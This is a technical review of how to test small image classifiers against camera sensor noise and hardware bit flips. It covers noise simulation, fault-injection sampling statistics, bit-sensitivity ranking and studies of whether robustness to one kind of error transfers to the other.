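A test can add noise to the raw sensor data, to the finished photograph, or to the small image that the network receives. Adding it to the raw data most closely imitates real sensor noise, but the tester needs raw files and a copy of the camera's processing. Most tests add noise at one of the other two stages, and the choice can change the strength of the noise severalfold.

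Resizing with averaging weakens noise that is already in the photograph, but not noise added afterwards. For example, shrinking a 5-megapixel photograph to 256 by 256 pixels reduces the standard deviation of its noise from 0.10 to about 0.011, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Photographs from different phones shrink by different amounts, so the same noise added before resizing ends up at different levels.

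Units cause similar confusion. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, a standard deviation of 0.10 equals 25.5 grey levels out of 255. If the tester adds the same 0.10 after the program has divided the pixel values by a fixed standard deviation, often about 0.225, it equals only 5.7 grey levels in the photograph. For impulse noise, the tester should also say whether the three colour values of a pixel change together. If each value independently has a 5% chance of being set to its minimum or maximum, about 14% of the pixels contain an error.

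The noise levels in a test should start at the noise the device produces in normal use and rise until the classifier fails. Fixed severity levels, like the five in ImageNet-C, are good for comparing networks but don't show which level matches the noise in images from a badly lit clinic.

Two raw photographs of the same still scene are enough for a first measurement of a camera's noise. Subtracting one from the other removes the scene and any fixed pattern, and the variance of the difference is twice that of the random noise. In the model with photon noise and read noise, a plot of noise variance against average raw value is a straight line. Its slope is the sensor's scaling factor α and its intercept is the read-noise variance σ², the two settings needed to simulate the noise.

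The classifier can provide a second check on the simulated noise. The tester photographs the same objects in bright and dim light, simulates the dim photographs from the bright ones, and compares how many labels change in the real and simulated dim photographs. If more labels change in the real ones, the simulation has left something out, perhaps stripes or the effects of the camera's denoising.

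### Which bits flip, and for how long

Fault injection means deliberately corrupting bits to measure the effect. *Large-Scale Application of Fault Injection into PyTorch Models* (2023) describes the settings of a typical fault injection program. The user chooses either weights or activations for each run, sets the range of bits that can flip, and decides whether large layers should receive more flips than small ones.

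The way a bit-flip test chooses layers can badly distort its result. ResNet-20, a small classifier with 20 layers, has 268,346 weights, only 432 of them in the first layer. If the test program picks every layer equally often, the first layer gets 5% of the flips, but particles striking memory at random would give it only 0.16%. Because first-layer weights are often sensitive to errors, the test could make the network look much more fragile than it is.

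Some tests save time by flipping only the bits that matter most. *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) concentrates on the sign bit and the eight exponent bits of FP32 numbers. If flips in the other 23 bits never cause a failure, the failure rate in such a test is about 3.6 times (32/9) the rate when bits are chosen at random from all 32.

A test can also hold a bit at 0 or 1 to imitate a permanent defect. Half of these faults change nothing because the bit already has that value. In *An Effective Iterative Statistical Fault Injection Methodology for Deep Neural Networks*, Ruospo, Sonza Reorda and colleagues tried every such fault in the FP32 weights of two classifiers and found that 1.16% of them caused wrong predictions in ResNet-20 and 1.11% in MobileNetV2. A bit flip always changes the bit, so the rates for flips would be twice as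 high, about 2.3% and 2.2%. The top exponent bit makes up 3.1% of the bits in an FP32 weight, so these rates are what one would expect if nearly all harmful flips were in that bit.

A bit-flip test should keep each weight fault in place for many images but draw new activation faults for every image, as *Towards a Safety Case* does. The paper applies each of 500 random weight-fault patterns to 1,000 images. Its weight test therefore contains 500,000 classifications but only 500 independent fault patterns. At 95% confidence, the measured failure rate can have a margin of error of up to 4.4 percentage points, however many images the tester adds.

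The number of bits flipped in a test should depend on what causes the flips in use. In *FKeras*, Weng, Meza and colleagues (2024) studied a chip that will sit close to the particle collisions at CERN, the European physics laboratory. They expect one flip every 15 seconds and a reload of the weights every four hours, so they flip 960 bits at once, the number that would build up between reloads. For a phone on the ground, flipping one bit at a time is realistic.

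Stutz and colleagues simulated low-voltage memory by giving every bit a random number between 0 and 1 and flipping the bit if its number was no larger than the bit error rate p. The numbers stay fixed as p rises, so a bit that is wrong at a low rate is also wrong at a higher one, as in real memory. They checked the simulation against error patterns from real chips. On a chip with scattered errors, one of their networks misclassified 9.4% of CIFAR-10 pictures when 2.75% of the bits were wrong. On a chip whose errors lined up in columns and mostly turned 0 into 1, it misclassified 9.0% when only 1.08% were wrong, so a test with scattered flips would have underestimated misclassification on the second chip.

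### Software, chip or beam

Most tests flip bits in a software copy of the network on an ordinary computer. Bires, Traiola and colleagues (2026) point out in *TreeFI* that this can be done before the final chip exists. This method is less accurate than simulating the chip's circuits, which takes much longer, or exposing the real device to radiation, which requires a special facility. Summarising earlier work, Esposito (2023) reports in *Reliability evaluation of Split Computing Neural Networks* that radiation permanently degrades the device and that radiation experiments are hard to repeat.

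A software copy contains only the network, so it misses faults in the chip's control circuits. A beam reaches those circuits, but the experimenter can't choose which bit flips and often can't find out afterwards. A compromise is to run the real program on the real chip and flip chosen bits with a debugger, a tool that can pause a program and change its memory. This method includes the effects of the memory layout and reveals crashes, but it is much slower than running the software copy on a desktop computer.

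### SPINE, a test on a microcontroller

Guimarães, Kersz and colleagues (2026), in *SPINE*, used a debugger to flip weight bits on an Arm Cortex-M3, a microcontroller core without floating-point hardware. Their networks sort satellite images of 28 by 28 pixels into six kinds of land cover. The networks have 840 or 3,744 weights of 8 or 4 bits each and are about 98 to 99% accurate.

Most fault-injection tests flip one bit, measure the effect and restore the bit. In SPINE the flips accumulate, as they would in a device that never reloads its weights:

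1. Run the intact program on every test image and save the outputs.
2. Flip one random bit among the weights of a single layer.
3. Run every image again and compare the outputs with the saved ones.
4. If all of them match, keep the flip and go back to step 2. If any differ, record the failure, reload the weights and start again.
5. After 100 failures, move on to the next layer.

The layers closest to the input were the most vulnerable. The exact number of flips that a layer tolerates is less informative than this ranking, because a run ends as soon as one output changes, even if the change corrects a wrong label. Testing more images would make every layer look weaker, and the paper doesn't state how many it used.

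Flips in low-order bits caused most of the silent errors, while flips in the sign bit of the 8-bit weights rarely caused any, although they change the weight most. Guimarães and colleagues explain that sign-bit flips tended to crash the program, which does not count as a silent error. But ordinary multiplication works with any weight, so it is unclear why a changed sign should cause a crash. Until someone finds the same pattern in another program, this result is a poor reason to leave the top bits unprotected.

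Guimarães and colleagues also compared two ways of storing 4-bit weights. The packed layout puts two weights in each byte, while the unpacked layout gives each weight its own byte and leaves four bits spare. Packed networks failed after fewer flips, and they conclude that packing severely degrades reliability. However, a packed network takes up half as much memory, so particles hit it half as often. If the spare bits are harmless, both layouts have the same number of vulnerable bits and should last equally long. Time to failure would therefore have been a fairer measure than the number of flips before failure.

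Accumulated bit flips matter mainly in space, the setting Guimarães and colleagues have in mind. On the ground, a network with 3,744 8-bit weights would have a bit flip about once every 11,000 years, even in 40 nm memory.

### How many flips to try

A classifier with 39.2 million weight bits has 39.2 million possible single flips, usually too many to test one by one. The usual formula for the size of a random sample comes from *Statistical Fault Injection*, a 2009 paper by Leveugle and colleagues:

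n = N / (1 + e²(N − 1) / (t² p(1 − p))).

Here N is the number of possible faults, e is the margin of error, t depends on the confidence level (1.96 for 95%), and p is the expected share of faults that cause a failure. Testers who don't know p use 0.5, which gives the largest sample. For N = 39.2 million and e = 0.01 at 95% confidence, the required sample is about 9,600 faults.

For large networks, the sample size hardly depends on N: halving the number of bits changes it by only a few trials. It is noticeably smaller only for very small networks, such as the smallest one in SPINE, whose 8-bit version has 6,720 weight bits and needs about 3,950 trials. Guimarães and colleagues used the formula in reverse, to calculate the margin of error of their finished test. Their margins are only approximate, because the formula assumes independent trials and flips that accumulate in the same run aren't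 independent.

A sample large enough for the whole network is too small to compare its layers. Ruospo, Gavarini and colleagues showed this on ResNet-20 in *Assessing Convolutional Neural Networks Reliability through Statistical Fault Injections*. For a margin of error of one percentage point at 99% confidence, the sample-size formula gives 16,625 faults, but only 27 of them fall in the first layer, so the margin for that layer is about 25 points. A one-point margin for every layer requires 307,650 faults, and a one-point margin for every bit position in every layer requires 4.9 million. The team cut the 4.9 million to 207,837 by estimating p, the probability that a fault causes a failure, for each bit position from the average change in the weights when that bit flips.

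A margin of error of one percentage point is also too wide when failures are rare. If 0.1% of the sampled flips cause a failure, the true rate could be as high as 1.1%. Ruospo, Sonza Reorda and colleagues start with a small sample, use the observed failure rate to calculate how many more faults they need, and repeat. For ResNet-20, a margin of 0.1 points at 99% confidence required about 70,000 faults on average, compared with 1.5 million when they assumed a failure rate of 50%. A margin of 0.01 points still required 5.3 million of the 17.2 million possible faults.

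Bires and colleagues reduce the number of trials by sorting the numbers in each layer into intervals where flipping a given bit has a similar effect, then running more trials in the intervals that are common or hard to predict. On average, they needed 45 times fewer trials for activations and 11 times fewer for weights than an earlier sampling method. Their method is for FP32 numbers. The savings would probably be much smaller for INT8 weights, because flipping a given bit changes the stored integer by the same amount whatever its value.

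### When no flip causes a failure

Even if none of the sampled flips causes a failure, the true failure rate may be above zero. If a share f of all flips is harmful, the chance that n random flips are all harmless is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives f ≈ 3/n, the highest failure rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence. Factories use the same rule. In an example from a column on Process Excellence Network, 300 products all pass a test, so the factory can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% are faulty.

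After 9,600 harmless flips, the 95% upper bound on the share of harmful bits is 0.031%, so up to about 12,250 of the 39.2 million bits could still be harmful. If 100 bits are harmful, a sample of 9,600 has only a 2.4% chance of including any of them. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 1.2 million trials.

The bound may be good enough for particle strikes at ground level. Of the roughly 7,500 weight bits that would flip each year across a million devices with 16 nm memory, no more than two or three should be harmful. The bound doesn't help against an attacker, who would look for those rare bits, and it doesn't identify which bits a designer should protect.

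### Ranking the bits with FKeras

FKeras estimates which weight bits would do the most harm if flipped, without testing every bit. It starts from the loss, the quantity that training minimises. Near the end of training, the loss has almost no slope in any direction, so the harm from a small change in a weight depends mostly on how sharply the loss curves. The Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, describes this curvature.

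The full table would be enormous, so FKeras finds only the few directions of steepest curvature. If vᵢ is one of these directions, λᵢ is the curvature along it, and θ is the list of all the weights, the scores of the weights are

λ₁(v₁·θ)v₁ + λ₂(v₂·θ)v₂ + … + λₖ(vₖ·θ)vₖ.

FKeras then lists the top bits of all the weights in order of score, followed by all the second bits, and so on. This order is only approximate, because the second bit of an important weight can matter more than the top bit of an unimportant one.

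Weng and colleagues checked the Hessian ranking on a small CIFAR-10 classifier by flipping each of its 459,520 weight bits in turn. The Hessian ranking had a correlation of 0.68 with the measured ranking, but so did a simple list with all the top bits first, in the order the software stores the weights. The Hessian helped much more in a network that compresses data from particle collisions, where its correlation for the top bits alone was 0.75, compared with 0.30 for the simple list. For an image classifier, the simple list is worth trying first.

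Weng and colleagues also report that one kind of statistical sampling missed 76% of the harmful bits in the CIFAR-10 classifier. This isn't a fair test of sampling, because a random sample of a quarter of the bits will find only about a quarter of the harmful ones but can still give a good estimate of the total number.

Random flips show how often accidents will cause harm, and ranking the bits shows which to protect first. To learn what an attacker could do, the tester has to search for the worst combination of flips. In Stutz and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, about 220,000 random flips raised the error rate of an 8-bit network from 4.3% to 11.3%, while at most 320 chosen flips pushed an undefended network above 90%, no better than guessing. Their search moves step by step towards a higher loss and can get stuck, so they ran it 80 times and reported the worst result, though a worse combination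 may exist.

### Measuring the damage

Mean accuracy over many random fault patterns doesn't show how much devices differ. With ordinary 8-bit quantisation and 0.5% of the bits wrong, Stutz and colleagues' network misclassified 24.8% of pictures on average over 50 patterns, with a standard deviation of 4.7 points. That average is accurate to about 1.3 points, but each chip has its own fixed pattern of weak cells, so its error rate can be much further from the average. If the error rates follow a bell curve, about one chip in 40 would misclassify more than 34% of pictures.

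The rate of silent data corruption depends on what counts as a wrong output. In the beam tests of Google's accelerator, any change in the 1,000 class scores counted, whereas the LeNet simulations recorded whether one image's label changed. Weng and colleagues call a bit sensitive if flipping it changes the label of at least one of 8,313 test images, and 82.72% of the bits in their CIFAR-10 classifier meet this definition. A bit can meet it even if flipping it rarely changes a label. For example, a flip that changes only one label in 5,000 (0.02%) has an 81% chance of changing at least one label in a test of that size.

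None of these measures separates serious mistakes from minor ones. The oral cancer study showed that, under noise, a network can miss most of the suspicious cases while its overall accuracy barely falls. Tests of a screening tool therefore need to count false negatives (missed cases) for each noise level and each fault pattern, and to count crashes separately.

### Noise and flips at the same time

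No published study seems to have tested sensor noise and random bit flips together on one image classifier. *Bit Error Robustness for Energy-Efficient DNN Accelerators* mentions ImageNet-C as related work but considers errors only in the weights. Stutz and colleagues flipped bits in weights, activations and stored input pixels, but measured each effect separately.

The closest published test is by Dangarikar and Merkel (2026), in *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*. They used a small network for handwritten digits, altered the pictures with small changes chosen to mislead it, and set a share of its weights to zero. These are not sensor noise or bit flips, but the experiment shows how to look for a combined effect. If A is the accuracy with neither error, A_d with altered pictures, A_w with damaged weights, and A_dw with both, the extra effect of the combination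 is

A_dw − A_d − A_w + A.

The interaction is zero if the two losses add up, and negative if the combined loss is larger than their sum. For Dangarikar and Merkel's unpruned network with 40% of its weights set to zero, it is 60.5 − 91.2 − 70.4 + 98.4 = −2.7 points. This result is too uncertain to interpret, because both accuracies with damaged weights had a standard deviation of about 30 points over five runs. Each run also used a newly trained network, so the spread reflects both differences in training and differences in which weights failed.

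### A protocol for one small INT8 classifier

An INT8 classifier with 4.9 million weights might decide whether a phone photograph shows a lesion that needs a referral. It runs at normal voltage at ground level, and its test set has 1,000 photographs that show such a lesion and 4,000 that don't. Before testing, the team sets a limit, for example that no single bit flip may lower sensitivity by more than three percentage points.

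The team first checks that the software copy of the network gives exactly the same outputs as the phone on all 5,000 photographs. It then measures the phone's noise from pairs of raw photographs, simulates the dimmest light in which people will use the phone, and compares the simulation with real photographs taken in that light. The main tests are:

| Test | Photographs | Damage to the network | Amount |
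|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Normal light, dimmest expected light, and two and four times that noise | None | 10 noise patterns per photograph |
| Random weight flips | Clean | One weight bit, kept for all photographs | 9,600 flips |
| Biases and scales | Clean | One bit, kept for all photographs | All bits, or 9,600 if there are more |
| Ranked flips | Clean | One of the highest-ranked weight bits | 1,000 flips |
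| Activation flips | Clean | One activation bit, new for every photograph | 10 per photograph |
| Noise and flips | Dimmest expected light | The same flips as in the clean tests | The same |

Biases and scales need their own test because random flips rarely hit them, yet a single hit can do great damage.

The 9,600 weight flips require 48 million classifications. A desktop computer classifying 5,000 images a second would finish in under three hours. The same test would take ten days on a microcontroller that needs 18.3 milliseconds per image, the speed of STResNetMilli on the STM32N6. The team should therefore run the full test in software and repeat a few hundred flips on the device, including all the harmful ones, to check the labels and look for crashes.

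In the combined test, each photograph should have the same noise pattern with and without the flip, so that any change in its label comes from the flip. Otherwise chance could hide a small effect, because a sensitivity of 87% measured on 1,000 photographs has a margin of error of about two points. The team should look for flips that stay within the three-point limit on clean photographs but exceed it in dim light, since separate tests of noise and flips would miss them. If none of the 9,600 random flips exceeds the limit in dim light, the team can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.031% of the weight bits would exceed it under the same conditions.

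If the phone instead runs its memory below the minimum safe voltage, single flips are no longer realistic. The team should replace them with at least 50 random patterns of flips at the expected bit error rate, plus any patterns measured on real chips. They should keep each pattern fixed across all the photographs, clean and noisy, and report the result for the worst pattern as well as the average.

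## Why the two kinds of error act differently, and whether robustness to one carries over

Sensor noise and flipped weight bits disturb the same weighted sums, so a network that tolerates one might also tolerate the other. The two errors are nearly interchangeable for a single neuron, but they behave very differently across a whole channel and from one photograph to the next.

### One neuron

Leaving out the bias, a neuron computes

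y = w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ.

Noise that adds ε to the inputs changes the sum by w·ε, and bit flips that add e to the weights change it by e·x. Trinh, Heinonen and colleagues (2024), in *Improving robustness to corruptions with multiplicative weight perturbations*, point out that a change in the weights can imitate a change in the inputs, because

wᵢ(xᵢ + εᵢ) = wᵢ(1 + εᵢ/xᵢ)xᵢ.

If noise raises an input from 0.5 to 0.6, the sum changes as if the weight on that input had grown by 20%. But no change in weight can reproduce noise on an input of exactly zero, which is common after ReLU. Reproducing noise through the weights would also require different weights for every photograph and every position in it, whereas a damaged weight is the same across all of them.

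A neuron multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, so the effect of an error in an input depends on the size of its weight, and the effect of an error in a weight depends on the size of its input. Training that shrinks the weights therefore makes the neuron less sensitive to input noise but leaves it just as sensitive to a given change in a weight. It may still help a little with bit flips if the quantisation range shrinks too, because each flip then changes the weight by less.

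In a deep network, both sensitivities also depend on how strongly the later layers react to a change in the first layer's output. *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks* (2021) used this common factor to connect them. *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations* (2023) gives the relation as

‖∇ₓf‖ ≤ (‖W‖ / ‖x‖) × ‖∇_W f‖.

Here f is the network's output, W is the table of first-layer weights, ∇ₓf and ∇_W f are the slopes of the output with respect to the pixels and those weights, respectively, and double bars denote overall size. If small changes in the weights barely move the output, small changes in the pixels can't move it much either.

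Robustness to pixel noise doesn't imply robustness to weight errors. A first layer can cancel a pattern of pixel noise completely, for example by subtracting neighbouring pixels that share the same error, while an error in one of its own weights still passes to the next layer. The relation between the two also holds only for very small changes, and it assumes the layer uses each weight once per image. A convolution reuses its weights at every position, which accounts for much of the difference between the effects of pixel noise and bit flips.

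### Across a whole channel

Suppose a convolution has a 3-by-3 window and 16 input channels, so each output is a sum of 144 products. The weights are all about 0.05 in size, and each input has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The error in one output then has a standard deviation of

0.1 × 0.05 × √144 = 0.06.

Many small classifiers average each channel over its whole grid just before the last layer. If the errors at the 49 positions of a 7-by-7 grid are independent, averaging reduces the standard deviation of the error from 0.06 to 0.06/√49, or about 0.009.

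Now suppose the inputs are clean but the top bit of one INT8 weight has flipped. With a quantisation range from −0.5 to 0.5, the weight moves by about 0.5. If its input is near 0.5 at every position, all 49 outputs and their average shift by 0.25 in the same direction. The shift is about four times the typical noise at a single position and 29 times the typical noise in the average.

These figures depend on some simplifications. Neighbouring windows share inputs, so their errors aren't fully independent. This makes no difference on average if the weights have random signs, but if all the weights are positive, the averaged noise is about 0.022 instead of 0.009. The shift from the bit flip is smaller if the damaged weight's input is often zero. The shifts all go in the same direction only if the inputs have the same sign, as they do after ReLU. In the first layer, where the program has subtracted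 an average colour, bright and dark areas shift the output in opposite directions.

Noise disturbs every channel, while the flip disturbs only one. With 256 output channels, the total squared error at one position is 256 × 0.06² = 0.92 for the noise and 0.25² = 0.06 for the flip, so the noise error is about 15 times as large. Averaging over the grid reduces the noise total to 0.019 but leaves the flip at 0.06, so the noise error is then about a third of the flip error.

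The same properties separate other errors that a device can suffer:

| Error | What changes | Size of the change | Still there in the next photograph? | Effect across a channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | Nearly every pixel | Usually small | No, the noise is new | Random, so averaging reduces it |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | Scattered pixels | Large | No | Scattered |
| Stuck sensor element | One pixel | Large | Yes | One small area |
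| Flipped top bit in a weight | One weight | Large | Yes, until a reload | Every position with a nonzero input |
| Flipped lowest bit in a weight | One weight | Tiny | Yes, until a reload | Every position with a nonzero input |
| Flipped bit in an activation | One activation | Tiny to large | No | One small area |

### Gradual decline and sudden failure

Sensor noise is new in each photograph, so as it grows, a few more pictures with small margins get the wrong label. Accuracy therefore declines gradually, and every device of the same design loses about the same amount.

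A flipped weight shifts the damaged channel by nearly the same amount for every photograph. In the example above, suppose the last layer's weights for the two leading classes differ by 0.4 on that channel. The shift of 0.25 then moves the margin by 0.1. A picture with a margin of 0.7 keeps its label. The label changes only if the margin is below 0.1 and the shift is towards the runner-up. Most flips cause a smaller shift and change almost nothing. A few cause a much larger one and push nearly every picture towards the same class, much like the run of "bird" answers in the proton test.

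Researchers already knew that accuracy tends to decline gradually as small changes to a network's parameters accumulate, but *Terminal Brain Damage* (2019) showed that a single flipped bit can do severe damage. In *Hessian-aware Training for Enhancing DNNs Resilience to Parameter Corruptions*, Pranto, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that 48% of the 21,840 parameters in a small FP32 network for handwritten digits had at least one bit that, when flipped alone, reduced accuracy by more than a tenth. If each of these parameters has only one such bit, usually the top exponent bit, then about 1.5% of all the network's bits can do this much damage.

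The average loss in accuracy can hide the difference between sensor noise and bit flips. If noise lowers accuracy by one percentage point on each of 1,000 phones, the average loss is one point. The average is the same if bit flips lower accuracy by 50 points on 20 of the phones and the rest lose nothing. A second photograph will often correct a mistake caused by noise, but the 20 damaged phones will probably repeat their mistakes until they reload the weights.

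There are exceptions for both kinds of error. Very strong noise can make a network favour one class. In the oral cancer test, salt-and-pepper noise led the network to call almost every photograph non-suspicious. This happens partly because ReLU turns random errors into a steady bias. Fixed-pattern sensor noise also repeats in every photograph.

Flips in low-order bits are usually milder than ordinary noise. Flipping the lowest bit of the weight in the example shifts each output by 0.002, which is less than the averaged noise. *RAPID-DNN* (2026), a study of how to divide networks among edge hardware, found that faults in high-order and sign bits reduced accuracy much more than faults in the lowest bit. When low-voltage memory flips thousands of bits, the combined effect can resemble random noise, and accuracy may fall smoothly as the bit error rate rises. But any one device applies the same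 wrong weights to every photograph.

### Flat solutions and large jumps

Flatness is the most common explanation of how a network could resist both kinds of error. A trained network is in a flat region if its loss rises only slowly as the weights move away from their trained values. If each weight changes by a small independent random amount with variance s², the expected rise in the loss is about

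½ × s² × tr(H).

H is the Hessian, the matrix of curvatures that FKeras also uses, and its trace, tr(H), is the sum of the curvatures in all directions. Halving the trace halves the expected damage from small weight errors. Low sensitivity to the weights also limits the damage from small pixel errors, because of the inequality for the first layer.

Flipping the top bit of a weight changes it by a large amount, so Pranto and colleagues tested whether flatness still helps. They compared ordinary training with several methods meant to produce flatter or more tolerant networks. One was sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which searches at each training step for the small weight change that raises the loss most, then trains the network to do well even with that change. Another, HERO, protects against small, bounded weight changes. Their own method adds an estimate of the Hessian trace to the loss.

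| Training | Accuracy on digits | Weights with a dangerous bit |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.73% | 48.3% |
| SAM | 97.15% | 48.6% |
| HERO | 98.27% | 47.0% |
| Hessian trace | 98.66% | 38.8% |

SAM didn't make this network flatter, so its result doesn't test whether flatness helps against bit flips. The average Hessian trace was 134 with SAM and 124 with ordinary training, and the values varied widely between runs. The Hessian method lowered the trace to 87 and reduced the number of dangerous weights by about a fifth. This suggests that flatness helps somewhat, although nearly two in five weights could still ruin the network.

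The limited benefit makes sense in FP32, where an exponent flip can multiply a weight by 2¹²⁸ and so move it beyond any flat region. In INT8 a flip keeps the weight within the quantisation range, so flatness may matter more, but Pranto and colleagues did not test this. They found that almost none of HERO's protection carried over to real flips, so other methods tested only on small weight changes may not protect against them either.

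### The same networks under noise and flips

The most direct test of whether the two kinds of robustness go together comes from Baldi, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *Loss Landscape Analysis for Reliable Quantized ML Models for Scientific Sensing*. They tested the same networks with noisy inputs and with flipped weight bits, in integer formats from 3 to 12 bits. Neither network is a classifier:

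- ECON-T compresses readings from a particle detector at CERN. It is the first half of an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress data and reconstruct them, and this half has only 2,288 parameters.
- The Fusion model is a convolutional network that looks at camera images of the plasma in an experimental fusion reactor and estimates the strength of an instability.

Baldi and colleagues trained each network in three versions, with three runs of each version at each precision. The baseline had no extra protection. Another version used Jacobian regularisation, which adds

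δ‖J(x)‖²

to the loss. J(x) is the table of slopes of every output with respect to every input, and δ sets the strength of the penalty. The remaining version used orthogonal regularisation, which adds

δ‖WᵀW − I‖

for the weight table W of a layer, where I is the table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If WᵀW equals I exactly, an error d in the layer's input has the same overall size in its output: ‖Wd‖ = ‖d‖.

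The two penalties should therefore protect against different errors. Jacobian regularisation limits only how strongly the network responds to changes in its inputs. Orthogonal regularisation stops layers from amplifying any error that reaches them, including one from a damaged weight in an earlier layer, but it doesn't reduce the error in the damaged layer.

Baldi and colleagues tested the inputs by adding Gaussian or salt-and-pepper noise, and the weights by flipping the five bits that FKeras ranked as most sensitive. The weight test is close to a worst case, since flipping the single highest-ranked bit in ECON-T did much more damage than flipping 100 random bits.

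| Change in the network | ECON-T | Fusion model |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer bits, noisy inputs | More robust | More robust |
| Fewer bits, five flipped bits | More robust | Less robust |
| Orthogonal regularisation, noisy inputs | More robust | More robust only at high precision |
| Orthogonal regularisation, five flipped bits | More robust at most precisions | No clear benefit |
| Jacobian regularisation, noisy inputs | Less effective than orthogonal | More robust only at high precision |

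In ECON-T, greater robustness to noise came with greater robustness to bit flips. In the Fusion model, reducing the precision improved robustness to noise but worsened robustness to bit flips, so choosing its number format from noise tests alone would have made it more vulnerable to flips.

Orthogonal regularisation protected ECON-T but reduced its performance on clean data, possibly too much for some uses, while Jacobian regularisation barely affected its clean performance. ECON-T responded similarly to the two kinds of noise, with performance falling steadily up to an intensity of about 20% and becoming unpredictable beyond that.

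Baldi and colleagues attribute the opposite trends to the shape of the loss. Besides measuring the Hessian trace, they looked for barriers by training a curved path between the weights of separately trained networks and checking whether the loss rose along it. At low precision, ECON-T had lower curvature and fewer barriers, while the Fusion model had more barriers. They conclude that gentle loss landscapes correlate strongly with robustness to both input and weight errors.

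The curvature results for the Fusion model don't fit this conclusion well. Its high-precision versions were less fragile under bit flips, although its Hessian trace rose with precision from 5 bits upward, which should have made them more fragile. Only the barriers matched the observed trend. With two networks and several measures of flatness, it is hard to tell whether a measure reflects a real cause or matched by chance.

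The comparison between formats also depends on whether each gets the same number of flips, such as five, or the same bit error rate. ECON-T has 6,864 parameter bits in the 3-bit version and 27,456 in the 12-bit version, so at the same bit error rate the 12-bit version would have four times as many flips.

It is also uncertain how far the results apply to image classifiers. Any shift in ECON-T's output makes the compressed data slightly worse, whereas a classifier's label stays the same if the shift is smaller than the margin. ECON-T is also tiny, and size seems to affect how sensitive a network is to bit flips. In 2024, Baldi, Campos and colleagues reported in *Reliable edge machine learning hardware for scientific applications* that flipping any weight bit harmed a small version of ECON-T, while only 6% of the bits were sensitive in a larger and more accurate version. They also cautioned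 that more study was needed to determine how closely flatness is linked to robustness and whether it causes it.

### Training on altered images

Most other studies of transfer use adversarial training, which trains a network on pictures with small pixel changes chosen to cause mistakes. These changes are much more harmful than random noise of the same size, so the studies are less relevant to camera noise than Baldi and colleagues' tests. They do show whether a network trained to resist altered inputs can also tolerate errors in its weights.

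Early evidence suggested that robustness to one kind of error does not carry over to the other. *Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in Adversarial Settings* (2019) found that the gap between training and test performance on CIFAR-10 was about 17% after adversarial training and 9% after ordinary training. The paper took this overfitting as a sign of lower fault tolerance, but that evidence is indirect at best.

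In *Non-Singular Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks*, Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021) trained small fully connected networks on handwritten digits, then searched for the most harmful combination of small pixel and weight changes. A network adversarially trained against pixel changes was less robust to weight changes than an ordinary one. A network trained to resist weight changes was only slightly more robust to pixel changes than an ordinary one.

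Their analysis gives a reason. If every weight in one layer can change by up to ε, the largest possible error in that layer's output is ε times the sum of the activations entering it. The largest error that pixel errors can cause in the same output depends instead on the size of the weights in earlier layers. Later layers amplify both errors by the same factor. Training can therefore reduce the effect of pixel errors by changing the early weights. If this doesn't make the activations smaller, it doesn't reduce the effect of weight errors.

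Tsai and colleagues also trained networks against both errors at once. Across all combinations of pixel and weight changes, the best of these networks had about 24% more area under its accuracy curve than the network with adversarial training alone. So a network can be robust to both kinds of error, but this one had to be trained for both. The weight changes in these tests were small and affected many weights at once, unlike a single flipped top bit.

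Dangarikar and Merkel found a similar disadvantage in their small network for handwritten digits. As they set more of the weights to zero, the adversarially trained network lost accuracy sooner than an ordinary one, and the gap became noticeable above 20%. They hypothesize that adversarial training moves the boundaries between classes away from the training pictures, and that damaged weights push those boundaries back.

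Pruning, which removes the smallest weights, had no consistent effect on how well the adversarially trained network tolerated failed weights. The researchers had expected it to make the network more fragile, since each remaining weight matters more. When 40% of the remaining weights failed, average accuracy on clean pictures was 70.4% without pruning, 93.6% with 40% of the weights pruned, and 72.4% with 80% pruned. These differences may be due to chance, because results varied widely between the five runs. The fault rates also count only the weights left after pruning, so a 40% fault rate in the network pruned by 80% destroys just 8% of the original number of weights.

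A weight stuck at zero is also a milder fault than a top-bit flip. Setting a weight of 0.05 to zero changes it by 0.05, while a top-bit flip that turns it into −0.45 changes it by ten times as much. The experiment suggests that adversarial training is a poor way to prepare for widespread weight failure, but it doesn't show what one flipped bit would do.

### Training with altered weights

Transfer in the other direction, from weight changes to input corruption, looks more promising, provided the weight changes are of the right kind. Trinh and colleagues turned their neuron formula into a training method that multiplies every weight by a random number close to 1 at each step, so the network learns to cope with something that resembles a change in its inputs. On the corrupted pictures of ImageNet-C, ResNet-50's average error was 58.6% with this method and 61.7% with dropout, which randomly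 switches off units during training. Its error on clean pictures was only slightly higher, at 23.8% compared with 23.6%. A small vision transformer improved more, with its error on corrupted pictures falling from 66.9% to 55.6%.

Adding random numbers to the weights, instead of multiplying by them, helped only slightly. This fits the formula, in which an input error changes each weight in proportion to that weight's size. It also makes the benefit less likely to extend to INT8 bit flips, because flipping the top bit of an INT8 weight changes it by 128 steps, whatever its size. An exponent flip in FP32 multiplies the weight, as Bacellar and colleagues point out, but often by a factor far outside the range used in training. Trinh and colleagues' main experiments cover damaged pictures but not flipped bits, so they show transfer only from weight noise to image errors.

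SAM gives mixed results on images. In *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) trained a version of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The network correctly classified 31.7% of pictures with adversarial changes after ordinary training and 51.8% after training with a strong form of SAM, with about the same accuracy on clean pictures. But on nine of the CIFAR-10-C corruptions, SAM scored 32.6% and ordinary training 34.9%, while two variants of SAM scored just over 36%.

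Adversarial training did far worse on those corruptions, with 15.7% or 23.1% accuracy depending on the type. This is surprising, and all the accuracies are low for CIFAR-10-C at medium severity, so the ranking is weak evidence. The results are still a reason not to treat adversarial robustness as a substitute for a noise test.

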